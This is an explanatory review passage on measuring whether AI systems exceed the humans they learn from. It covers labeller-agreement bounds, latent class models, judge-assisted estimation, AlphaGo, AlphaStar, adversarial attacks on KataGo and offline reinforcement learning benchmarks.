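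A system can be better than the average labeller and still fail this test. Suppose there are three labellers, each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. A system whose errors are also independent would need a true accuracy of about 93% to score above 0.906, or about 96% to pass with self-pairs included. A system at 92% would outperform the average labeller but fail both versions of the test, so failing is not evidence that a system is worse than the average labeller.

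### Results for sentiment and inference

Xu and colleagues applied the method to published scores on two datasets for language models from 2020 and earlier. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences from film reviews, which the model labels as positive or negative in SST-2 and grades on a five-point scale in SST-5. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model labels whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

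| Task | Human maximum, self-pairs left out | Human maximum, self-pairs included | Best model's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 0.660 | 0.790 | 0.591 |
| SST-2 | 0.939 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| SNLI | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.919 |

The best models on SST-2 and SNLI passed both versions of the human maximum, while no model passed either on SST-5. Because the test sets are finite, Xu and colleagues also calculated a confidence score:

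confidence = 1 − exp(−2*Nt*ᵤ²) − exp(−2*Nt*ₗ²)

Here *N* is the number of test items, *t*ᵤ is an allowance added to the average pairwise agreement, and *t*ₗ is an allowance subtracted from the model's score. The two allowances add up to the gap between model and human, and an optimiser chooses the split that makes the confidence as high as possible. The best SNLI model received a confidence of 0.9999, while the best SST-2 model received only 0.62, largely because that test has 1,821 items compared with SNLI's 10,000.

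Both figures use the lower human maximum. With the guaranteed maximum of 0.904, the same formula gives the SNLI model a confidence of only about 0.7. Both calculations account for chance in the choice of test items, but their results depend on the assumptions about people and models being true.

The lack of a result on SST-5 is hard to interpret. A human maximum of 0.660 corresponds to an average pairwise agreement of about 44%, so two people usually chose different grades for the same sentence. Some of this may be carelessness, but some may be real disagreement. Plank warns researchers not to treat such disagreement as noise in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues try to separate the two by estimating how consistent each annotator is with their own answers. Where stable differences of opinion remain, Xu's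 method has no single true accuracy to bound.

### When the system has learned the same mistakes

The method's weakest point is its assumption about wrong votes, which on yes/no questions requires the system to correct at least half of them. The near-copy described earlier corrects only 5% of the labeller's errors. If that labeller's answers serve as the key, the near-copy scores 0.95, above the human maximum of 0.906, and the test certifies it as better than the average labeller, even though its true accuracy is 0.86 and the labeller's is 0.90. A program that reproduced the vote exactly would score a perfect 1.00, whatever mistakes the vote contained.

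A model can end up in this position without copying any particular person. If most people read a certain kind of sarcastic review as praise, both the training labels and the majority vote on the test will mark it as positive. A model that learns this pattern will be scored as correct when it repeats the error. Random guessing satisfies the assumption because it doesn't favor the mistakes people make, but a model trained on their labels does.

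Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers. They generated 100 images of coloured shapes and asked ten crowdworkers which colour was most common in each, then did the same for shapes. When one worker was right about the shape, another was right 58.6% of the time, compared with 54.2% overall, so correct answers were positively correlated. When the human vote on shapes was wrong, a weaker model was right 57.9% of the time and a stronger one 89.5%. On colours, both models were right every time the vote was wrong.

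These results support the assumption about people but do little to support the one about models trained on human labels. The image models had learned to detect objects in computer-generated pictures and then counted the objects they detected, so they could not have learned people's counting mistakes. The language models had learned from human labels much like those in the test.

A few shared mistakes would be enough to undo the SNLI result. If the majority vote were wrong on 5% of the sentence pairs, and the best model repeated nine-tenths of those errors and corrected the rest, its true accuracy would be 0.919 − 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.879, which equals the lower of the two human maximums. Nobody knows whether the real figures are close to these. Xu and colleagues advise collecting a small set of true answers to check the method's assumptions, but they say no such answers are available for the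 language tasks.

Even when both assumptions hold, the certificate shows only that the system beats the average labeller. In the example with three labellers who are each right 90% of the time, a system that is right 93% of the time could qualify, even though the labellers' majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If the labellers differed in skill, the system could also be less accurate than the best of them.

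### Estimating every judge's error rate

Statisticians had been working on a more ambitious version of this problem since the 1970s. They wanted to estimate how often each judge is wrong, rather than bound an average, again without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for doctors who disagree about a patient's condition, and Hui and Walter (1980) developed one for diagnostic tests. Both are latent class models, in which the true answer is an unobserved category that explains how often the judges agree.

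The agreement formula shows how this can work. For judge *i*, write *c*ᵢ = 2*h*ᵢ − 1, which is 0 for someone tossing a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. If errors are independent and *a*ᵢⱼ is the agreement between judges *i* and *j*, the formula becomes 2*a*ᵢⱼ − 1 = *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ. Three judges provide three such equations, and solving them gives

*c*₁² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1).

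Suppose two people, A and B, agree with each other on 74% of questions, while a system agrees with A on 86% and with B on 77%. For the system, *c*² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so *c* is 0.9 and its true accuracy is 95%. The same calculation gives 90% for A and 80% for B, so the three agreement rates are enough to show that the system is more accurate than either person.

Dawid and Skene's method works even when questions have more than two possible answers and judges make some kinds of mistake more often than others. It starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority vote, and uses these answers to estimate each judge's error rates. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

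Error rates are identifiable if the data can determine them uniquely. A diagnostic test has two error rates, one for missed cases and one for false alarms, so two tests in one population involve five unknowns, counting the share of people who have the disease. The results provide only three independent numbers, because each patient falls into one of four combinations of positive and negative and the shares add up to one. Many different sets of error rates would therefore fit equally well. Hui and Walter added a second population, which brings one more unknown and three more numbers, for six of each. This works only if each test has the same error rates in both populations and the disease is more common in one than in the other. Using a third test in a single population also balances the count, at seven of each.

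Even then, the agreement rates would not change if all the true answers were reversed and every judge's answers stayed the same. Researchers have to rule out this possibility by assuming that the judges are, on the whole, better than chance.

The greater problem is that the judges' errors may not be independent, especially when the system learned from one of the other judges. Suppose A and B are again right 90% and 80% of the time, but the system is now a near-copy of A, with a true accuracy of 86%. It agrees with A on 95% of questions and with B on 71.6%, while A and B agree on 74%. From these rates, the three-judge formula gives an accuracy of 100% for A, 95% for the system and 74% for B, the same results as if A's answers were always correct. These estimates fit the three agreement rates exactly, so researchers could not detect the error from those rates alone.

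Judges can also err together because some questions are misleading. In the earlier example, each judge is right 75% of the time on 70% of the questions but only 25% of the time on the rest, so each has a true accuracy of 60%. Any two of them agree on 62.5% of questions, and the formula puts their accuracy at 75%. Adding more judges of this kind doesn't help, because the model fits perfectly when it treats the most popular answer as the truth. Xu's human maximum is more robust here. It gives √0.625, or about 79%, which is a loose upper bound but still above the true 60%.

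Researchers can allow for some dependence between judges, but each extra quantity they estimate requires more judges, more populations or outside information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses outside information to account for errors by language models that mark other models' answers. The method builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate, and an extended version allows the judge's reliability to vary by type of output. Any such method needs a defensible source for its assumptions about the judge, and for a system beyond human level, more human labels alone can't be that source.

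### Experts who can only rule answers out

Another approach is to ask people easier questions. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses judgments like this to estimate a system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Their procedure assigns one specialist to each of the *K* possible answers. For each question, the evaluators pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer belongs to that person's field. A yes supplies the correct answer, and a no rules one option out. Because the choice of specialist is random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. A system that gives a wrong answer will therefore hit the ruled-out option once in every *K* − 1 times on average. If *q* is the share of questions on which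 the system avoids the ruled-out option, then

estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%. Specialists can rule out an answer without knowing the right one, so in principle the estimate can show that a system is more accurate than any of them. Evaluators could score a human generalist on the same questions in the same way.

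A ruled-out option contains less information than a correct answer, so evaluators need more of them to estimate a system's accuracy with the same precision. If each question has *K* options and the system's accuracy is *A*, they need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many ruled-out options as correct answers. That is about 3.4 times as many with four options and an accuracy of 85%, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

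Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on standard benchmarks using small language models. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, accuracy measured with the full answer key was 78.0%. Three samples, each with 300 correct answers, gave an average estimate of 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The same number of ruled-out options gave 77.0%, but with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. On 496 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate was 10.8% from ruled-out options and 19.4% from correct answers. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, generally gave steadier results.

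Yin and colleagues generated the rejections in these experiments from the known answers, without using specialists, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists would sometimes rule out the right answer, and the formula multiplies the effect of their mistakes. If 2% of rejections are wrong and the system answers all of those questions correctly, its estimated accuracy falls by 6 points with four options and by 30 points with 16. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap, and they note that existing methods for handling noisy rejections could be added.

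The approach is therefore most promising where specialists are much better at ruling out their own field than at finding the answer. The questions also need a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems could be put in this form, for example by asking engineers whether a bug comes from their part of a product.

### How many true answers are still needed?

True answers, such as biopsy results, are often obtainable but expensive, so evaluators can collect a few and rely on a cheaper judge for the rest. Prediction-powered inference, a common technique, uses the true answers to measure the judge's bias and then subtracts it. Suppose a judge approves 92% of a system's answers to 10,000 questions. On another 200 questions with known answers, the judge approves 93% of the system's answers, but only 89% are correct. The judge's approval rate is 4 points too high,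 so the corrected estimate of the system's accuracy on the 10,000 questions is 88%.

The correction does not require the judge's errors to be independent of the system's. But the 200 known answers limit how precisely the bias can be measured, however many marks the judge provides. Dorner and colleagues prove that, if ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks, the judge's marks can replace at most a share ρ² of the true answers. They also show that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the system's answers. In that case, a study that would have needed 1,000 true answers without the judge still needs at least 500.

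An accurate system makes few mistakes, and a judge who errs as often as the system can't reliably find them. If both are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the judge marks 18% of the system's answers wrong, and half of those are actually correct. The judge's work can then replace about 39% of the true answers otherwise needed. That work becomes less useful as the system moves ahead of the judge. If the system improves to 95% while the judge stays at 90%, two-thirds of the answers marked wrong are correct, and the judge's work can replace only about 25% of the true answers.

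In practice the savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot responses. With judges that simply marked answers right or wrong, the saving exceeded one half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The same mathematics applies to human judges, and Dorner and colleagues point out that crowdworkers' labels are of little value if their majority vote is less accurate than the system under test.

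The limit is less restrictive when judging an answer is easier than producing it. A judge who makes half as many mistakes as the system can replace up to three-quarters of the true answers. The theorem also covers only methods that remain unbiased without assuming anything about the judge's errors. Latent class models and the bounds of Xu and colleagues make such assumptions and can therefore work without true answers, but a system that has learned its labellers' mistakes is likely to violate those assumptions.

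Where true answers exist, a few hundred may be enough. For example, if people are known to be right 90% of the time and a system gets 93% of a random sample right, about 280 true answers are enough for the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy to exclude 90%. Using a judge no better than the system could reduce that number to 140 at best.

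## Have game-playing systems trained on human games surpassed the players?

Games provide the clearest evidence that a system can surpass the people it learned from, because a Go program's win counts even if it played a move no professional would consider. Games also make it fairly easy to see how much those people contributed, since developers can test each part of a system separately in matches.

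Ratings turn match results into a measure of strength. In the Elo system, which began in chess, a player rated *R*_A who meets a player rated *R*_B has an expected score of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 230 points, the power of ten comes to about 0.27, so the expected score is 1/1.27, or 79%. The formula also predicts results between players who have never met, but only by treating strength as a single quantity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often.

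### What human games gave AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to imitate human players. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a neural network to predict human moves, using about 28 million positions from an online Go server. The players ranked from 6 to 9 dan, the server's strong amateur grades. The network predicted the human move correctly in 57% of new positions.

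When the network chose moves without looking ahead, its rating was 1,517. Two commercial programs that had reached 6 dan on the same server were rated 1,929 and 1,888. The comparison is rough, partly because the programs may have earned those ranks with different versions, but it suggests that the network would have won about one game in ten against its weakest teachers. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' chess models, which lost their advantage when their teachers were stronger.

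Most of AlphaGo's strength came from search. The program simulated thousands of continuations before each move, and at each step of a simulation it followed the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*).

*Q* is the average result of the simulations that have included the move, *P* is the probability that the imitation network gives it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The program therefore started with the moves that humans favored, and relied less on human habits as it ran more simulations. To evaluate the position at the end of a continuation, AlphaGo averaged two estimates. One came from quickly playing out the game, using a simpler imitation of human moves. The other came from a "value network" that predicted the winner.

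The value network depended on reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues had a copy of the imitation network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After a day, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. They then used it to generate 30 million self-play games and trained the value network on one position from each. A value network trained on the human games had largely memorised their results, and its error was about twice as high on new positions as on those it had trained on.

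| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network, no search | 1,517 |
| Imitation network, search and quick playouts | 2,416 |
| The same, with the value network added | 2,890 |
| The same, on many machines | 3,140 |

The second version had learned only from human games, yet search made it about 500 points stronger than the 6-dan programs. The value network added another 474 points. Silver and colleagues estimate that one dan on the server equals roughly 230 points, which would put a 9-dan player near 2,600. By that estimate, the full program had passed even its strongest teachers. It still used the imitation network to suggest moves, because this worked better than the stronger network from reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues think this is probably because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

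A single match is weaker evidence than the ratings. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. A player has a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five games against an equally strong opponent. Fan Hui was also well below the world's best, which is why the later match against Lee Sedol mattered.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, learned entirely from self-play. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that it won 89–11 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Human games gave the original AlphaGo a useful start, but Go programs did not need them to become stronger than people.

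### AlphaStar and its best teachers

Human games mattered more in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time without seeing everything the opponent does. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe DeepMind's AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They first trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, all rated above 3,500 on the game's own scale. They then refined it on 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200. The resulting network had an average rating of 3,699, better than 84% of players but near the bottom of its teachers' range.

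Reinforcement learning raised AlphaStar's final agents above 99.8% of ranked players. The agents trained for 44 days in a league that included "exploiters", opponents meant to find weaknesses in the main agents. The three main agents, one for each of the game's races, had final ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. All three were far better than the average teacher. But only one rated above 6,200, the minimum for the elite games in the training data, so the result does not show that AlphaStar had surpassed its best teachers. *SCC*, a paper on a later StarCraft II agent, reports wins over top professionals at a live event.

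Smaller experiments showed how much AlphaStar depended on human play. On an internal rating scale, agents trained without human data scored 149, and agents trained only to imitate humans scored 936. Agents that started from imitation and were continually steered towards human strategies during further training scored 1,540. An agent exploring at random is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to build an air force and use it well, so it may never learn that the strategy works.

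Critics also questioned whether AlphaStar had played under the same conditions as its opponents. In December 2018 an earlier version beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by 5–0 each. The critics objected that no human could match its speed and precision. It also did not have to move a camera around the map as people do, and TLO was not playing his usual race. MaNa later won a game against a prototype that did use a camera.

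For the 2019 ratings, Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar a camera and limited it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw, and waited another 370 milliseconds on average between observations. It performed fewer actions per minute than its human opponents, but this does not establish that the matches were fair, because a computer can place each action exactly. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such matches have no accepted standard of fairness. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) refers to "professionally approved conditions", but the professional quoted as approving them in the research paper is TLO, one of its authors. He found AlphaStar's control excellent, though not beyond what a human could in theory achieve.

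AlphaStar's ratings also came from anonymous games, 30 per race for the final agents, so opponents had little chance to study the system and prepare. Vinyals and colleagues say these games did not directly measure how easily people could exploit it in repeated play.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Researchers have since run that kind of test on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo is far stronger than any professional, though it learned by self-play and had no human teachers. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could get the network's output for any position, but had no access to its internal workings.

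The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules favoured the attacker. This attacker won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second attacker exploited a more serious weakness: it induced KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

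This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

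Elo ratings cannot describe these results. A 97.3% score implies the attacker is about 620 points stronger than KataGo, which is much stronger than professionals, yet amateurs much weaker than professionals beat the attacker.

KataGo's developers first addressed the weakness by starting a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a 2023 version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against the same version searching about 4,000 positions per move.

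Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo that had trained on more of these positions. They also built their own defence by alternately training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and then trained new attackers against each version.

| Defended version | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
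| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table does not show a trend. Most of them used new forms of the ring attack. The one that won 91% of its games instead got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The attacker that won 81% needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on the version it beat. Tseng and colleagues also tried a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was the cause, but ring attacks beat that too.

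The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. But each version learned to handle only the forms of the attack it had seen, without learning the general idea, which people can easily explain to novices. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) still lists this kind of weakness as a reason for caution when using KataGo to judge other players' moves.

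### Average and worst cases

A program's average-case performance is its mean chance of winning against the opponents it normally meets, and its worst-case performance is its lowest chance of winning against any opponent it might meet. Suppose a program has a 99% chance of beating ordinary opponents but only a 3% chance against someone who knows its weakness. Its worst-case performance is then 3%, but if one opponent in a thousand knows the weakness, its average falls only from 99.0% to 98.9%, a change too small to show up in a normal rating.

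Professionals also have a low worst-case win rate, since they almost always lose to KataGo. Comparing the lowest win rates would therefore not show that people are better. Tseng and colleagues use a more informative standard called human robustness, which requires a program not to make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. KataGo fails this standard despite being much stronger than any human on average. Human robustness is close to Cunningham's super-strong standard, which compares a system with the best person on each question.

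The test was also harder on KataGo than a match is on a person, because the attackers could practise against an opponent that never changed. A professional who lost a ring of stones this way would probably watch for it in the next game. However, many deployed systems are also fixed programs that anyone can probe repeatedly. Developers can look for some faults without training an attacker, for instance by checking whether a chess engine evaluates equivalent positions the same way.

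### What players learned from the machines

If Go programs' play reflects knowledge that professionals lack, professionals might be able to learn it from them. Results of games between professionals cannot show whether they have, because if everyone improves equally, their win rates stay the same. Researchers therefore use a strong program to grade each move by how much it changes the player's chance of winning.

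Shin and colleagues (2023) graded more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 in this way. They found that decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared, and that novel moves became more common and more closely associated with good play. *Computers and chess masters* describes a similar study by Choi and colleagues, in which move quality was fairly stable until a free program based on the new methods came out in 2017. Move quality then rose by two percentage points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. A natural experiment supports the idea that the programs caused the improvement. Go players who had no access to the programs while serving in the Korean army did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

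The weakness of these studies is that they use the program's own evaluations to grade the players. Players who copy its moves get better grades whether or not they understand them, and would also get credit for copying its mistakes. KataGo is strong enough that its evaluations are a reasonable guide in ordinary positions, but even there the results depend on the measure used. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if KataGo estimated that it lost at least three points. By this count, programs in computer tournaments made errors on 21% of their moves and recent professionals on 5%. The programs were giving up points to protect a winning lead, or playing on in hopeless positions where a professional would resign. When the researchers counted only positions where both sides still had a real chance of winning, the rates were 2.1% for the programs and 4.4% for the professionals.

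It is also hard to say how much of the change in human play is due to AlphaGo and its successors. Cerioli and colleagues measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depended on one another, using about 150 professional games for each four-year period from 1980. On this measure, professionals' games became more like the programs' games, but the shift began around 2008, when weaker Go programs were already improving. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games played since 1600 and found that the new programs had only a modest, short-lived effect on opening moves. This is consistent with the evidence of better play, since players can improve in the rest of the game while keeping familiar openings.

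Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach players patterns found in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by self-play. The researchers looked for patterns in its network's internal activity that distinguished the continuations it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another program learn and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They then found chess positions that illustrated each pattern they kept.

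In one such position, most players would continue attacking the enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve positions like this, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried again. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters' choices matched AlphaZero's more often afterwards.

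This is evidence that AlphaZero's play contains ideas that the best players do not normally use but can learn to recognise. The experiment had only four participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also measured success by whether the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move, and did not test whether the lessons helped them win games.

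## Does offline reinforcement learning beat the demonstrators when the policy can be run?

AlphaGo and AlphaStar went beyond their human training games by playing many more games themselves. Offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded decisions, because experimenting on a robot or a power grid can be slow, expensive or dangerous. But researchers mostly develop the methods in simulators, so after training they can run the learned policy (the rule for choosing actions) and see how well it does.

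A policy's return is the total reward it collects in one episode, which is a single attempt at a task such as a game or a trip through a maze. The behaviour policy is the decision rule that produced the records, and it may belong to one person, a group of people or a program. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, the whole purpose of using offline reinforcement learning in practice is to get a policy better than the best behaviour in the data. That is a higher standard than beating the behaviour policy's average return.

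### Joining the good parts of different records

Suppose Ann and Ben walk from a start to a goal, and both pass through the same midpoint. Ann takes 2 steps to the midpoint and 8 more to the goal, while Ben takes 8 steps and then 2. Each needs 10 steps, but a policy that follows Ann to the midpoint and Ben from there needs only 4. Combining parts of different records in this way is called stitching.

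An algorithm can find the short route by working backwards from the goal. Let each step cost 1, so that the return is minus the number of steps. The value *Q* of taking action *a* in state *s* is the immediate reward *r* plus the value of the best action *a*′ in the state *s*′ that follows:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

From the midpoint, Ann's continuation is worth −8 and Ben's is worth −2, so the midpoint is worth −2. From the start, Ann's way to the midpoint is worth −2 − 2 = −4, and Ben's is worth −8 − 2 = −10. The policy therefore takes Ann's way to the midpoint and Ben's way from there.

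Behaviour cloning can't do this. A clone that copies both people equally, and doesn't remember how it reached the midpoint, takes 4 steps a quarter of the time, 16 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise, for an average of 10. Keeping only the shorter record doesn't help either, because both are the same length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the Decision Transformer, which learns to continue recorded sequences towards a requested return, is also weak at stitching, because no record shows the complete combination.

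The stitched route beats both demonstrators over the whole trip, but on each leg it only equals the better of the two. The advantage grows with the number of decisions. Someone choosing at random between two options 20 times gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts, but gets any particular one right half the time. The records are therefore much more likely to contain every right choice somewhere than to contain one perfect attempt. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) makes this argument about scheduling problems, where a policy trained on poor and even random schedules produced better schedules than those in its data. Stitching requires the records to overlap. Two robot arms rarely pass through exactly the same position, so the system has to recognise when two situations are similar enough for the same continuation to work.

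### Why rarely tried actions look too good

The backward calculation depends on value estimates, which are mostly guesses for actions that the demonstrators rarely took. Suppose a state has ten such actions, each really worth 50, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 65. Because the formula takes the maximum, it systematically selects the estimate with the most favourable error, which also inflates the values of the states leading up to this one. An agent that could practise would try the action, receive about 50 and correct its estimate. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, an offline learner cannot test its predictions in this way.

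The usual remedy is to be suspicious of anything the data do not support. One method, TD3+BC, chooses the policy π that maximises

α *Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − (π(*s*) − *a*)²,

where *a* is the action the demonstrator took. The second term penalises the policy for straying from the records, and a larger α gives more weight to the value estimates. Conservative Q-learning instead lowers the estimates for actions outside the data, and implicit Q-learning avoids estimating values for unrecorded actions at all. Other methods train several networks and use the lowest of their estimates.

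Too little caution can make a policy much worse. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, varied the weight on the value estimates in TD3+BC, where a higher weight means less caution, across nine simulated running and hopping tasks. On a scale where 100 is a reference expert, the average score was 66.6 for the lowest range of weights, 41.9 for the middle range and 19.3 for the highest. But too much caution leaves the policy imitating the demonstrators. A conservative learner also has no basis for assigning a high value to an excellent action that no demonstrator tried, so most of its potential improvement comes from choosing well among the actions the demonstrators took.

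### What a score above 1 means

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how often offline reinforcement learning beats the demonstrators. The researchers trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets, half from Atari games and half from tasks with continuous movements, such as walking, getting through mazes and handling objects. People produced seven of the datasets by controlling a robot or a simulated hand, and machines wholly or partly produced the rest. The researchers compared ten methods on the movement tasks and five on Atari, tried up to about 200 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, and ran every finished policy for 100 episodes.

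They normalised the returns so that different tasks could share a scale:

score = (*R*(policy) − *R*(random)) / (*R*(data) − *R*(random))

Here *R*(random) is the average return from acting at random and *R*(data) is the average return in the dataset. A score above 1 means only that the policy beat the average of whatever produced the data, even though Omi and colleagues call *R*(data) "expert" performance. Suppose three demonstrators average 50, 60 and 70 and contribute equally, while random actions earn 0. A policy that averages 63 scores 1.05, although it falls 7 points short of the best demonstrator.

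Omi and colleagues report each method's score on each dataset, averaged over the best quarter of that method's settings. The table shows the number of datasets on which at least one method scored above 1, excluding five Atari games with almost no reward to earn. It also shows the number on which behaviour cloning was enough, trained either on all the records or only on those with the highest returns.

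| Source of the data | Datasets | Some method above 1 | Cloning above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, a trained program | 52 | 33 | 30 |
| Movement tasks, wholly or partly machines | 50 | at least 31 | at least 24 |
| Movement tasks, people | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Tuned policies beat the average of their data on about 60% of the datasets, but often by small margins. On roughly half of the movement tasks where some method scored above 1, its lead was less than 10%. Picking the best of several methods after seeing their scores also inflates the counts somewhat.

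Some of these gains come from removing noise, as with the chess models that played better at low temperature. The Atari program picked its actions at random according to its own probabilities, so a copy that always takes the most probable action may beat it without learning anything about rewards. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) object to this kind of comparison in *NeoRL*. A factory that wants better software usually already has a working controller, and engineers add noise to its actions only to collect more varied data. They therefore compared learned policies with the noise-free controller, and found that many methods did not clearly beat it. Plain cloning also outperformed the more elaborate methods on nearly half of their tasks. The published version makes a milder claim, that some of the algorithms were less competitive than cloning and the noise-free policy.

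The results on human data are weaker than three successes in seven datasets suggests. All three successes came from a simulated kitchen, where people had operated a robot arm through virtual reality. In two of those datasets, people often did chores other than the four that earned reward, which lowered their average return. The best methods scored about 2.5 and 2.9 there, largely because they concentrated on the rewarded chores. In the third dataset, people completed all four chores in order, and the best score was 1.03, with a margin of error that includes 1. No method reached 1 on the other four datasets, each of which holds 25 demonstrations by people controlling a simulated hand. The best scores there ranged from 0.9 for turning a pen to almost zero for moving an object to a target. Policies often beat machine demonstrators in this study, but none clearly beat people who were trying to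 do the same task. The failures on the hand datasets may be due as much to having only 25 demonstrations as to the methods.

### How much does reinforcement learning add to copying?

Filtered cloning, which imitates only the records with the highest returns, is a simple way to beat the demonstrators' average. It uses the rewards only once, to decide which records to keep, and doesn't estimate any values. If the three demonstrators above made equal numbers of records, a system that copied only the best demonstrator would score about 70/60, or 1.17. Any claim for a more elaborate method should therefore include a comparison with filtered cloning. Omi and colleagues found it hard to beat. It came first on Atari, with plain cloning second. On the movement tasks, ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions instead of one at a time, did best overall.

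Value-based methods did especially poorly on human data, where ACT and another imitation method ranked highest. On the kitchen dataset with all four chores in order, plain cloning scored 0.89 and implicit Q-learning scored 0.22. But Omi and colleagues found that rankings on one kind of machine data were also a poor guide to rankings on another, so human data may not be uniquely difficult.

Learning values clearly helps on some tasks. In one, the system had to learn to balance a pole on a moving cart from the records of a program that had barely begun its training. Filtered cloning scored 1.7, while three value-based methods each scored 11.1. This fits the theory in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022), which finds that value-based methods do better when rewards are rare or the data are noisy, particularly on long tasks. With enough noisy data,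 these methods can even outperform a clone of an expert.

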